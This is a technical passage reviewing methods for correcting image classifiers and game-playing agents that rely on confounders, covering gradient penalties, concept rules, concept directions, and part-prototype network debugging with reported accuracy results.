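Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on images of digits and clothing with grey squares, and on about 21,000 images of skin lesions, some of which have a coloured patch beside a benign lesion. They call the gradient penalty RRR, after the title of Ross and colleagues' paper, and its Grad-CAM version RRR-G. All the marks came from programs or existing outlines. The table gives accuracy on test images where the known confounder was random or absent, and training time on the clothing images.

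| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 95 s |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 489 s |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 284 s |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,205 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 445 s |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 341 s |
| Altered copies (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 179 s |

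No method was best on every dataset. RBR was best on the digits, but it was the slowest and lost eight points on the skin lesions. HINT did not help on the clothing, presumably because rewarding the network for using the garment did not stop it from using the square. None of the methods improved accuracy on the skin lesions.

Training with altered copies took the least computation but required many more marked images than RRR, which needed only a few dozen. Careless marking also hurt altered copies more. When the program marked only half of each square, their gain shrank from 20 percentage points to 7 on the digits and from 29 to 3 on the clothing, because the other half still revealed the answer. RRR kept almost all of its gain on the digits and about three quarters of it on the clothing. For anyone marking images by hand, that difference probably matters more than the one or two points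 separating the best methods in the table.

The comparison favors the methods that use a penalty in one way: for the digits and clothing, Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the test images. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000, and someone with a real confounder would usually have no test set free of it to find them with. Some of the methods also failed during training when the penalty was badly set.

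The study's most revealing test used meaningless marks, small rectangles that touched neither the digit nor the square. A method that works by following the user's marks should gain nothing from these. CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained from correct marks. RBR lost 22 points, though its results varied widely from run to run.

### Does a better map mean better reasons?

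*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) had already found the same problem with HINT. Visual question answering (VQA) systems answer questions about pictures, but they often guess from the question alone because some answers are much more common than others. In the study's test set, the common answers differ from those in the training data, so guessing fails. An ordinary system got 40.1% of the answers right. After training with HINT, using maps of where people had looked in the pictures, it got 48.2%. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown examples in which a system tuned with HINT relied on more appropriate regions of the picture.

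Shrestha and colleagues then inverted the maps, so that HINT rewarded the system for using the regions people had ignored, and it scored 48.0%. With random regions it scored 48.1%, even when the program drew new ones on every pass through the data. A related method called SCR behaved the same way. The researchers think any such interference makes it harder for the system to memorise which answers are common. HINT lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%, and that drop helped on a test that penalises guessing. To check this, they removed the maps and penalised the system for giving any answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data. That system scored 48.9%.

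Systems trained on the human maps relied on relevant regions more often than systems trained on the other maps. But even with HINT, the region that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones only 30% of the time. Accuracy did improve, but not because of the marks, and finding this out required training on the wrong marks too.

The saliency map can also improve while the model's behaviour stays the same. Friedrich and colleagues use a wrong-reason score, which is the share of a marked region that a map still highlights. They scale the map's positive values to between 0 and 1 and count a pixel as highlighted if its value exceeds the average across the test images. For an uncorrected network on the digits, 23% of the square was highlighted according to gradients, 39% according to Grad-CAM and 60% according to LIME. After correction with RRR, which penalises gradients,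 the scores were 0%, 13% and 32%. After correction with RRR-G, which penalises Grad-CAM values, they were 12%, 1.5% and 33%. Each method did best on the map it trained the network to change, so a user who checks the correction on that map will overestimate its effect. Some of the improvement carried over to the other maps. Across all methods, data and maps, the score fell in 49 of 54 comparisons.

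On the skin lesions, the scores mostly fell but accuracy on images without patches did not rise. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods improve explanations even when they do not improve accuracy. It seems at least as likely that RRR changed the explanations without removing the network's reliance on the patches. The researchers also tested each network on a set in which the benign lesions had patches. The uncorrected network did 4.6 points better on that set than on the one without patches, which suggests that it was using the patches to recognise benign lesions. If RRR had removed this reliance, the gap should have shrunk. Instead, it grew to 6.1 points, even though the wrong-reason score on the gradient map halved. The benign lesions in the two sets may differ in other ways, so the gap is not a pure measure of reliance on patches.

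A gradient map can change without the network's reasons changing. The squares on the digits have ten shades, one for each digit. A network's output could depend on the shade in steps, staying flat around each of the ten shades and rising steeply between them. A tiny change to the square in any training picture would then have no effect, so the gradient there and the penalty on it would be zero, yet the network would still read the digit from the shade. Another network could give the same answers on every training picture with a gentle slope in place of the steps, and its map would highlight the square. Ross and colleagues are right that gradients are faithful to the network, but only to how it responds to very small changes.

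The networks in the decoy experiments evidently stopped relying on the squares' shades, since RRR restored their accuracy when the shades were random. A developer can only find out whether a network still relies on a confounder by changing the confounder and checking the predictions, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the agar. They acknowledge that their approach assumes faithful explanations and that researchers have not settled whether deep networks allow them.

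Two partial remedies have been proposed, though neither removes the need to test the model's predictions. Friedrich and colleagues suggest training against a mixture of saliency methods, which would make it harder for a model to change one map without changing the others. Satriani and colleagues tried Bounded Logit Attention, a module in the network that selects the features the network uses, so the explanation isn't reconstructed afterwards. In most of their comparisons, it gave slightly better accuracy than Grad-CAM.

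### The cost of a mark

In most of these experiments, programs drew the marks on every training picture, which no person would do for 60,000 images of clothing. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* argues that an interactive system needs far fewer marks, because users only have to correct the faults that a model displays. RRR needed only a few dozen marks on the decoy pictures, which supports this, but the confounder in those pictures was always a grey square in a corner. A confounder that varied more in shape and position would probably need more marks.

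Correcting one fault may also reveal another. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in the skin images, the maps highlighted dark corners in some of the images, a possible confounder they had not known about. The marks against the patches did not cover the corners, so a user would have to make a new set of marks.

All of this effort repeats one statement. The plant physiologist could say in one sentence that the background is never a valid reason, and this was true of every leaf in the collection, but the penalty could only use it as a separate mask for each image. A mask could at least express her objection, because the agar and the leaf occupy different pixels. Friedrich and colleagues chose their confounders for the same property. An objection to the leaf's colour alone would have had the same problem as the red sports car, because the colour and the leaf occupy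 the same pixels.

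## What can a rule about concepts say that a marked region cannot?

ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, provides a simpler version of the red sports car example. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours no longer match in the test images. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained a small neural network that got 100% of the training digits right but only 23% of the test digits. It classified one test image, a zero in the colour used for nines during training, as a nine. The Grad-CAM map for this prediction highlights the zero, where a person would also look. The network had used the digit's colour instead of its shape, but, as with the car, marking a region cannot separate the two.

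Teso and Kersting's scheme doesn't cover this case, in which the prediction is wrong but the explanation looks right. An earlier attempt to fix the problem with CDEP, using a penalty designed for this dataset, reached only 31% accuracy on a version with inverted colours. A developer could instead add copies of each digit in random colours, much as CAIPI adds wolves on other backgrounds, and this would probably work. But the developer would then have to specify in the program that the model should ignore colour, because the user's mark doesn't convey that. Stammer and colleagues wanted people to state it themselves, so they had users correct a table of named attributes instead of the picture.

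### The gray cube

Their experiments use CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders of various sizes, colours and materials. They built CLEVR-Hans from it and named it partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes.

| Class | Every image contains | Confounder in the training images |
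| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is gray |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

An outline cannot separate the cube from its gray colour, because both cover the same pixels. Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images with the same confounders, and 750 test images in which the cube can be any colour and the sphere can be metal or rubber. A model that does well on the validation images but badly on the test images is probably relying on the confounders.

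The researchers' model has two modules. The first uses slot attention, which divides a network's encoding of an image among a fixed number of slots (here ten), with one object per slot. The module identifies each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and records them in a table with a row for each object and a column for each possible value. A large gray cube, for example, has a 1 under "large", "gray" and "cube" and a 0 under "red". The second module is a set transformer, a neural network that assigns the table to a class and gives the same answer whatever the order of the rows. The model is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with named symbols.

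To explain a prediction, the program scores each cell of the table with a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a table of zeros, moves gradually to the real table, and measures along the way how fast the output changes with each cell:

IGⱼ = (zⱼ − z̃ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(z̃ + α(z − z̃))/∂zⱼ dα

Here g is the set transformer's output for the class, z is the real table, z̃ is the table of zeros, and α is the fraction of the way from one to the other.

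A toy classifier shows why it helps to use gradients along the whole path instead of only at the input. Suppose the classifier adds 1 for "cube" and 3 for "gray" and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. A gray cube gets a probability of 0.98. The gradients at the input are only 0.02 for "cube" and 0.05 for "gray", because the probability is already close to 1. Integrated Gradients gives 0.12 and 0.36, which add up to 0.48, the full difference between the probability for a gray cube and the 0.50 for an empty table.

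The program drops the negative scores, shows the user the rest, and highlights the objects in the picture whose rows have high scores. She can see that "gray" mattered, which the saliency map could not show.

### From a rule to a mask

The user can respond with a rule for one image, every image of a class, or the whole dataset. The program compares the rule with each image's table and builds a mask with a 1 in every cell the rule refers to and a 0 elsewhere. If several rules apply to an image, a cell gets a 1 when any of them refers to it.

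The mask for "never use gray" has a 1 in the gray column of every row, in every image. Training then applies Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty to these cells instead of pixels. One sentence from the user produces masks for all 9,000 training images, whereas acting on the plant physiologist's objection required an outline of each leaf.

Positive rules, such as "class 1 needs a large cube", use a different penalty, the squared difference between the mask and the explanation. This penalty raises the scores of the relevant cells and lowers all the others, so it also discourages the model from using anything the rules leave out.

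### What the corrections achieved

The researchers compared this model with an ordinary image network. A program supplied the corrections for both. It gave the image network outlines of the objects that matter to each class, and it gave the neuro-symbolic model the true class rules. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five training runs. Every model scored at least 96% on the validation images.

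| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network, corrected saliency maps | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Neuro-symbolic model, corrected concept explanations | 91.3% | 95.0% |

On the three-class data, the outlines moved the image network's saliency maps onto the right objects but barely changed its accuracy. This is expected, because a network rewarded for using the cube can still use the cube's colour. The rules raised the neuro-symbolic model's accuracy by 9.6 points.

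The gap between 70.8% and 91.3% overstates the effect of the rules, though. About 11 points of it existed before anyone corrected the neuro-symbolic model, probably because a property such as material is easier to use when it has its own column than when a network has to find it in the pixels. The uncorrected model still relied on the confounders despite having the right concepts available, as its fall from 98.6% on the validation images shows.

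The simulated user was also implausibly well informed. Someone who can state the complete rule for each class and has an accurate table of the objects could classify the images with three if-statements, without training anything. When the researchers gave the set transformer perfect tables, the corrected model was nearly perfect, so most of its remaining errors came from mistakes in converting the images to tables.

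A real user is more likely to notice one fault and object only to that. When the researchers tested this with the single rule against gray, accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The overall figure is the average of the classes, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Stammer and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the model began to put images from the other classes into class 1 once it no longer expected a gray cube there. The corrected model's overall accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

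The rule has a loophole too. Every object has exactly one colour, so the model could infer that a cube is gray from the 0s in all the other colour columns, which the rule does not cover. Forbidding every colour column would close the loophole, but class 3 is defined by colour, so the user would have to forbid them for images of class 1 only, which the scheme allows. To get this right, she has to know how the table encodes colour, and most users would not.

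On CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven classes, marked regions did raise accuracy, by 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.0 points the rules added to the neuro-symbolic model. Stammer and colleagues think the larger dataset is easier because a large gray cube can appear by itself in images of other classes. With more classes there are more such images, so gray becomes a weaker sign of class 1. If that is right, marked regions fail when the confounder shares its pixels with a valid feature and the data do little to separate the two. When the data partly separate them, showing the network which objects matter can be enough.

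The neuro-symbolic model also had trouble learning some of the rules in CLEVR-Hans7. Two classes require counting, for example three spheres in the left half of the picture. Corrections reduced the error in the model's explanations by 29% for these two classes and by 62% to 73% for the other five. The researchers suspect that the set transformer counts poorly. So even when a correction uses only concepts the model already has, the model may have trouble learning the required combination.

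### A vocabulary supplied in advance

The user could object to "gray" because the table already had a column for it. The researchers had pretrained the slot-attention module on the original CLEVR images, which lack the confounders of CLEVR-Hans, using the correct attributes of every object as labels. They assumed near-perfect perception so that they could study the second module. If the slot-attention module had learned its colours from images in which every large cube was gray, its "gray" column might have partly recorded size and shape, and a rule against gray would not have meant what the user intended.

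Later work on the same images depends on similar help. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) describes a symbolic reasoner, NEUMANN, that avoids the confounders, and attributes its success to carefully designed background knowledge and perception trained on CLEVR. Without the right background knowledge, concepts offer less protection against confounders. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), a neuro-symbolic concept learner still did worse on the test images than on the validation images. According to *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, the main challenge for this approach is choosing the basic concepts and connecting them to what a model has learned.

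In some applications the table comes with the data. A bank's loan applications already have columns for salary, age and employment, so a loan officer can edit a rule directly. The same overview describes two ways to put her edit into effect:

- **Overlay** leaves the model as it is. It stores the edited rule beside the original and, when a new application falls under the rule, transforms the application before the model sees it. This needs no retraining, but the results get worse as the officer's rules move further from what the model learned.
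- **FROTE** generates artificial applications that follow the edited rule and retrains the model on them together with the real data. It can cope with larger changes.

Both let the officer correct one part of the model's behaviour without writing rules for the rest. But rules that cover many cases can contradict each other, for instance when two officers edit overlapping rules, and somebody then has to decide which takes priority.

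### The other paddle

Video games provide a table too, because the program that runs the game keeps track of every object. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used this information in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* to correct agents that learn Atari games by trial and error. Their agents receive a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Fixed functions compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one, and a small network learns to choose actions from these. The researchers then converted the network into a decision tree that a person can read.

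In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.6%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent played no better than one choosing actions at random. Ordinary deep networks trained on the screen image also played no better than random, although their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for in a good player.

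The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It could now play with the opponent hidden, and it scored 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before the correction.

Unlike the gray cube example, Pong has a ball and an opponent's paddle that occupy different pixels, so a user could have marked the paddle as irrelevant if she had known to. The saliency map failed because it gave her no reason to object. But the agents' vocabulary also includes relations, such as the distance between the two paddles, which have no pixels of their own. A user can forbid the agent from using this distance and still let it use the opponent's position for other purposes. The people sorting Enron's email wanted this kind of term, but their classifier lacked it.

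Users can also reward an agent for relations they want to see, but a poorly chosen reward can teach the wrong behavior. In a skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the two flags of the next gate, and it learned to stop between them. They then rewarded progress toward the flags instead of position, and added a reward for speed. The average score improved from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player.

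In all these experiments, the researchers acted as the users and read the objects from the game's memory almost without error. In a test with simulated detection errors, agents still learned about as well in all but one of the games. The list of objects also does not describe the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*, so a user could not refer to the maze in a correction unless someone added it to the list.

### Rules for photographs

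Photographs don't come with a table of concepts, but another model can find the concepts. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, to map named concepts, so people don't have to draw outlines. This also allows finer distinctions than foreground and background. But the guidance still consists of regions, and maps of "red" and "car" would cover much the same part of a red sports car.

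Other methods look for the concept inside the network. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) changed a photograph classifier so that it processed snow as if it were asphalt road, to help it recognise vehicles on snowy roads. The edit needed one example and applied wherever the network detected snow, including in categories the example did not come from. Such an edit replaces one concept with another, whereas a user who objects to a confounder usually wants the network to ignore it.

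Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, provide a way to do that. Somebody first sorts a set of images by whether they contain the confounder. At a late layer of the network, each image corresponds to a list of numbers called activations, and the method finds the direction in which the two groups' activations differ:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, t is 1 if the image contains the confounder and 0 otherwise, and ā and t̄ are their averages. Further training then penalises the squared rate at which the output changes as the activations move in direction h. This is the same gradient penalty as before, applied to a direction instead of to marked pixels. A direction has no location in the image, so it can represent something that affects every pixel.

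The researchers tested this on four confounders, three of which they had planted. The table gives the accuracy of one of their networks, VGG-16, on test images that contain the confounder. The corrections came from known labels and from masks made by a program.

| Confounder | No correction | Marked pixels (RRR) | Concept direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra brightness in X-rays of hands | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
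| Nearly invisible message hidden in skin images | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp on photographs | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collar in portraits, when predicting hair colour | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

Marking pixels did not help with the brightness confounder, because the mask had to cover the whole X-ray and so ruled out the bones too. On the collars, which are in a definite place, marking pixels worked almost as well as the concept direction. The collars are the only confounder in the table that the researchers did not add themselves.

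The method also lets the user choose which classes a rule applies to. The timestamp was a confounder for photographs of tench, a kind of fish, but the network may need timestamp features to recognise a digital clock. Two older methods that suppressed the direction for every class reduced accuracy on clocks and similar categories. The new penalty was applied only to the output for "tench" and did not reduce accuracy on those categories.

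However, a direction is less certain to represent a concept than a column headed "gray". Researchers usually find a direction by fitting a classifier, such as an SVM, to separate the two groups of images. Dreyer and colleagues compared such directions with the actual change in activations caused by adding the confounder, and found alignment below 60%, compared with over 90% for the formula above. A direction may also overlap with something the network needs. In a different network, ResNet-18, correcting for brightness lowered accuracy on ordinary X-rays from 75.1% to 71.1%.

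Concept explanations can also identify the wrong concept. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes images in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. A standard test of how sensitive a network is to a direction in its activations can give colour a high score even if the network has learned to use the lines. A user who trusted that score would forbid colour, which the network was not using.

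### When people choose the concepts to remove

None of the corrections described so far came from independent users. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to choose concepts for removal. One of the models was a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first scores a picture on a list of concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Its task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its concepts included "beach", "lake" and "forest" as well as parts of birds. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

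The original model's worst-group accuracy was 25.8%. Deleting the concepts that people had rejected lowered it to 13.9%, probably because the model had relied on them so heavily that it had learned little else. Retraining the model without them raised it to 33.2%. But the retrained model relied on substitutes, including "water" and "bamboo", which were now among its most important concepts. The rule against gray has a similar loophole, since in both cases the prohibited information is available under another name.

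Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the rejected concepts to change the training data. It records how strongly each training picture shows them and gives more weight to pictures that break the unwanted pattern, such as a waterbird on grass. To find the weights, it shuffles the labels to make a second dataset in which background and label are unrelated, then trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If the classifier gives a picture a probability η of coming from the shuffled data, the picture's weight is η/(1 − η), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4 and 0.4 gives 0.67. CBDebug also blends images of the rejected concepts into pictures that fit the unwanted pattern too well.

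This raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, and average accuracy from 63.5% to 73.6%. Weighting without blending did at least as well on the worst group, at 55.6%. The improvement over simple removal is large, but the exact figures are unreliable because the results varied widely across the six sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. When a large language model chose the concepts instead of people, CBDebug reached 58.3%, so a person may not be needed to pick out confounders as obvious as a beach behind a bird.

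CBDebug removes a concept for every class at once. That suits the bird task, where no background is a valid reason for a prediction, but it would not suit a user who wanted to rule out timestamps for fish and keep them for clocks.

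## How does a user correct a model that compares images with prototypes?

A part-prototype network stores pieces of its training images, called part-prototypes, and classifies a new image by how closely its parts match them. A user can point at a stored piece and reject it, even if she has no name for what it shows. The network doesn't need a list of concepts like the one somebody had to give the model before users could forbid "gray" or reject "beach".

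### How the network reaches a prediction

Chen, Li and colleagues introduced this design, called ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and tested it on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The network classifies a photograph in three steps.

1. **Embed the patches.** An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a seven-by-seven grid. Each cell stands for a patch of the photograph and holds a list of numbers describing it, called an embedding.
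2. **Compare them with the prototypes.** Each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. The network measures its distance from all 49 patches, converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest.
3. **Add up the scores.** Each species has ten prototypes of its own. A species' total is a weighted sum of the similarity scores, and the species with the highest total wins.

The similarity between a prototype p and a patch with embedding z is

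similarity = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between them and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when they are identical. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Leaving out ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

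Training pulls at least one patch of each photograph toward a prototype of the photographed species and pushes the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype has a picture. The user sees that picture beside a heat map of where the new photograph matches it, along with the similarity score and its weight. The network adds up these weighted scores to make its prediction, whereas LIME and Grad-CAM reconstruct an explanation afterward.

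However, training uses only the species labels. If a species usually perches on branches, a branch can become one of its prototypes.

### Marking the pixels a prototype may match

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a ProtoPNet on mammograms to classify the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outward). The model had high validation accuracy but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the images. A radiologist on the team marked the relevant part of the edge in 30 images. For the other training images, the researchers used the rectangles that radiologists had drawn around each mass.

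IAIA-BL turns these marks into a penalty similar to the gradient penalty, but applies it to the prototypes' heat maps. If a prototype belongs to the image's own class, the penalty grows with how strongly the prototype matches anything outside the marked area. If it belongs to another class, a match anywhere in the image adds to the penalty.

The prototypes matched more relevant parts of the images. Among the pixels that matched a prototype most strongly, 94% were inside the rectangle, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet, and 41% were on the part of the edge that the radiologist considered relevant, compared with 24%. The network also classified edges somewhat better. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.951, compared with 0.911 for ProtoPNet. But the test set had only 78 images, and the confidence intervals overlap. Barnett and colleagues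 had also changed each prototype's score from its single best match to the average of its nine best-matching patches, and they credit that change with a large improvement. The marks may therefore have contributed little to the accuracy.

### Rejecting the prototype itself

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, give an example in which every training photograph of a crested auklet, a seabird, has a blue square on it. The network learns the square as a prototype. It then misclassifies auklets without the square, and it labels a Laysan albatross with one as an auklet. To correct this with IAIA-BL, the user would have to mark the relevant area in one photograph after another. Bontempelli and colleagues' method, ProtoPDebug, lets her reject the prototype:

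1. The program takes each prototype in turn and displays the training images that match it most strongly (five in the bird experiments), with the matching area highlighted.
2. The user marks a match as confounded if it shows something like the blue square. If it shows something particularly good, such as the bird's head, she can mark it as valid.
3. The program cuts out the box containing 95% of the match, embeds it, and adds it to a list of forbidden or valid cut-outs. The user decides whether a forbidden cut-out applies to one class or to all of them.
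4. After the user has been through all the prototypes, the program retrains the network. The rounds continue until she finds no more confounders.

Retraining adds two terms to ProtoPNet's usual loss, each multiplied by a constant that sets its strength:

L_forget = (1/C) Σ_y max act(p, f)

L_remember = −(1/C) Σ_y min act(p, g)

C is the number of classes and act is the similarity score. For each class y, p ranges over its prototypes, f over its forbidden cut-outs and g over its valid cut-outs.

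The forgetting loss penalises the closest match between a prototype and a forbidden cut-out in each class. If an auklet prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.02 from the blue square, its similarity is 3.93, and training can reduce the loss a great deal by moving the prototype away. At a squared distance of 2, the similarity is only 0.41. If a second prototype in the class also resembles the square, it then becomes the closest match, and training moves it next.

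The remembering loss does the reverse by finding the weakest match between a prototype and a valid cut-out and rewarding the network for strengthening it. If the user approves both the auklet's head and its wing, the weakest match may be between the head prototype and the wing cut-out, so training would pull the head prototype toward the wing. Taken literally, the formula encourages prototypes that mix parts. This probably did little harm in practice, because Bontempelli and colleagues switched the term off for birds and, in their final experiments, gave it a very small weight for X-rays.

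Rejecting one cut-out can replace many masks because the forbidden cut-out is an embedding, and the network compares embeddings from every photograph with the same prototypes. A mask covers pixels in only one photograph, so it does not help with the next one, where the square is in another corner. The final sum uses only the similarity scores, so if no prototype matches the square, the square should not affect any prediction. This depends on the network giving every instance of the confounder a similar embedding. Identical blue squares easily meet that condition, but patches of sea or foliage vary more and may need several rejections.

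The user can also reject snow as a reason for "wolf" while keeping it as a reason for "winter". CBDebug, which Enouen and Galhotra also tried on a prototype network, does not allow this.

Deleting the bad prototype would be simpler, but it can fail, as the conference version of the paper shows. In one network, both prototypes of a class had learned the coloured square, so deleting them would have left the network with no way to recognise the bird. When the researchers added a term that forced the two prototypes to differ, one still matched the square and the other matched something irrelevant. Like the waterbird model, the network had learned little besides the confounder.

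### Squares, branches and X-rays

The conference version compares ProtoPDebug with IAIA-BL on five bird species. The researchers put coloured squares on the training photographs of three species and left the test photographs clean. Given one forbidden cut-out for each of the three colours, ProtoPDebug did as well on the test photographs as a network trained without the squares. With three masks, IAIA-BL did no better than an uncorrected network. It still did worse than the network trained without the squares when it had masks for every training photograph, 150 before the researchers made rotated and skewed copies. The researchers made all these corrections knowing where the squares were, and a repeated square is the ideal case for a cut-out.

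The next experiment used natural backgrounds and real annotators. Bontempelli and colleagues chose 20 species for which ProtoPNet relied heavily on the background, and corrected the five worst. For each round, they recruited ten new native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Participants saw highlighted patches and decided whether each covered part of the bird or only background. The program treated a patch as a confounder if at least 80% of participants chose background.

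The task was easy for participants, who took six seconds per image on average and agreed with each other 96% of the time. In the first round they rejected 19 of 97 patches, including branches and sky. The retrained network mostly avoided these but picked up a new confounder, the sea behind one species. Participants rejected six of 74 patches in the second round. They rejected three of 78 in the third, but every prototype passed because none had a confounder in its best match. The average F1 score for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Two species gained 0.26 each, while another gained only 0.01.

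Bontempelli and colleagues also corrected a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its training images contained confounders from the way hospitals had taken and labelled them, and the test images came from other collections. The researchers supplied the corrections and rejected only obvious faults, such as matches on the arms or outside the body. The network's F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over the session. Without the remembering loss in the last two rounds, it ended at 0.40.

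If these F1 scores are averages over the two classes, a program that called every test image positive would score 0.26, and one that called every image negative would score 0.40. So the uncorrected network did no better than giving every image the same label, and the corrected one did better but was still far from useful. Ruling out elbows does not teach a network what an infected lung looks like, and the researchers point out that a medical expert could have given more detailed guidance about the lungs.

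### Learning from ratings

A user who reviews every prototype in every round may have thousands to check, since ProtoPNet stores 2,000 for the 200 bird species. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) collect people's ratings of a sample of prototypes and train a second network, a reward model, to predict the ratings of the rest.

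Six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each of 700 highlighted photographs from 1 to 5. The score depended mainly on how much of the highlighted area covered the bird, and raters could add or subtract a point for how characteristic the body part was. The researchers used 500 of these ratings to generate 49,000 comparisons between pairs of photographs. The reward model learned to predict which photograph in each pair people had rated higher, and was right about 90% of the time on pairs made from the other ratings. The researchers had left out pairs with close ratings, which made the task easier.

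The program then corrects the prototypes in two ways. It moves mediocre ones toward similar patches with higher predicted ratings, and it replaces the worst with random training patches that pass a threshold. These changes alone make the predictions much less accurate, because the rest of the network is still fitted to the old prototypes. With one image network, VGG-19, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4%. Retraining with ProtoPNet's usual loss raised it to 79.6%. Five of the six networks ended up more accurate than before the corrections, by at most two percentage points, and the sixth lost 0.3 points. On average, the share of the strongest matches that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 87%.

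The ratings clearly improved which parts of the images the prototypes match. It is less clear whether they caused the small gains in accuracy, which might have come from replacing prototypes and training for longer. A comparison with random replacements would help test this, since random maps helped as much as human ones in the experiments on HINT.

Li and colleagues mention two further limits. Raters judged one photograph at a time, so a prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the wing in another can still get high ratings. Raters may also give low ratings to a texture or contrast that distinguishes two species if they find it confusing.

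### Choosing another network instead of retraining

Retraining takes time, and it does not guarantee that the network will comply. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by computing a large set of good networks in advance and picking one that satisfies the user. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss on the training data is below some limit. Finding this set for a whole neural network is infeasible, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the embeddings and prototypes fixed and varies only the weights in the final sum. It approximates the set as

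½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ θ − L(w\*)

where w is a list of weights, w\* is the list with the lowest loss L, θ is the limit, and H describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from w\*. The solutions form an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Any point in that slice is an acceptable network without the prototype.

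Suppose there are two prototypes, each with a best weight of 1, and changing the weights by a and b raises the loss by ½(a² + 1.8ab + b²). The user removes the first prototype, so a is −1. If the second weight stays the same, the loss rises by 0.5. If the second weight increases to 1.9, the loss rises by only 0.095, because the two prototypes have similar functions and the second can compensate for the loss of the first. If the program allows the loss to rise by up to 0.1, it would accept the removal and adjust the second weight. In a real case, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415. If the prototypes had less in common, so that the middle term were 1.0ab, the smallest possible rise would be 0.375, and the program would report that it could not remove the prototype.

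Donnelly and colleagues tested this with 31 people recruited through Prolific. They had added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 of the 200 bird species, then trained a network on all 200. The participants removed any prototype that focused entirely on a square, and the researchers then made the same removals with four methods.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (points) |
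| --- | --- | --- |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 min | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 min | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 min | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
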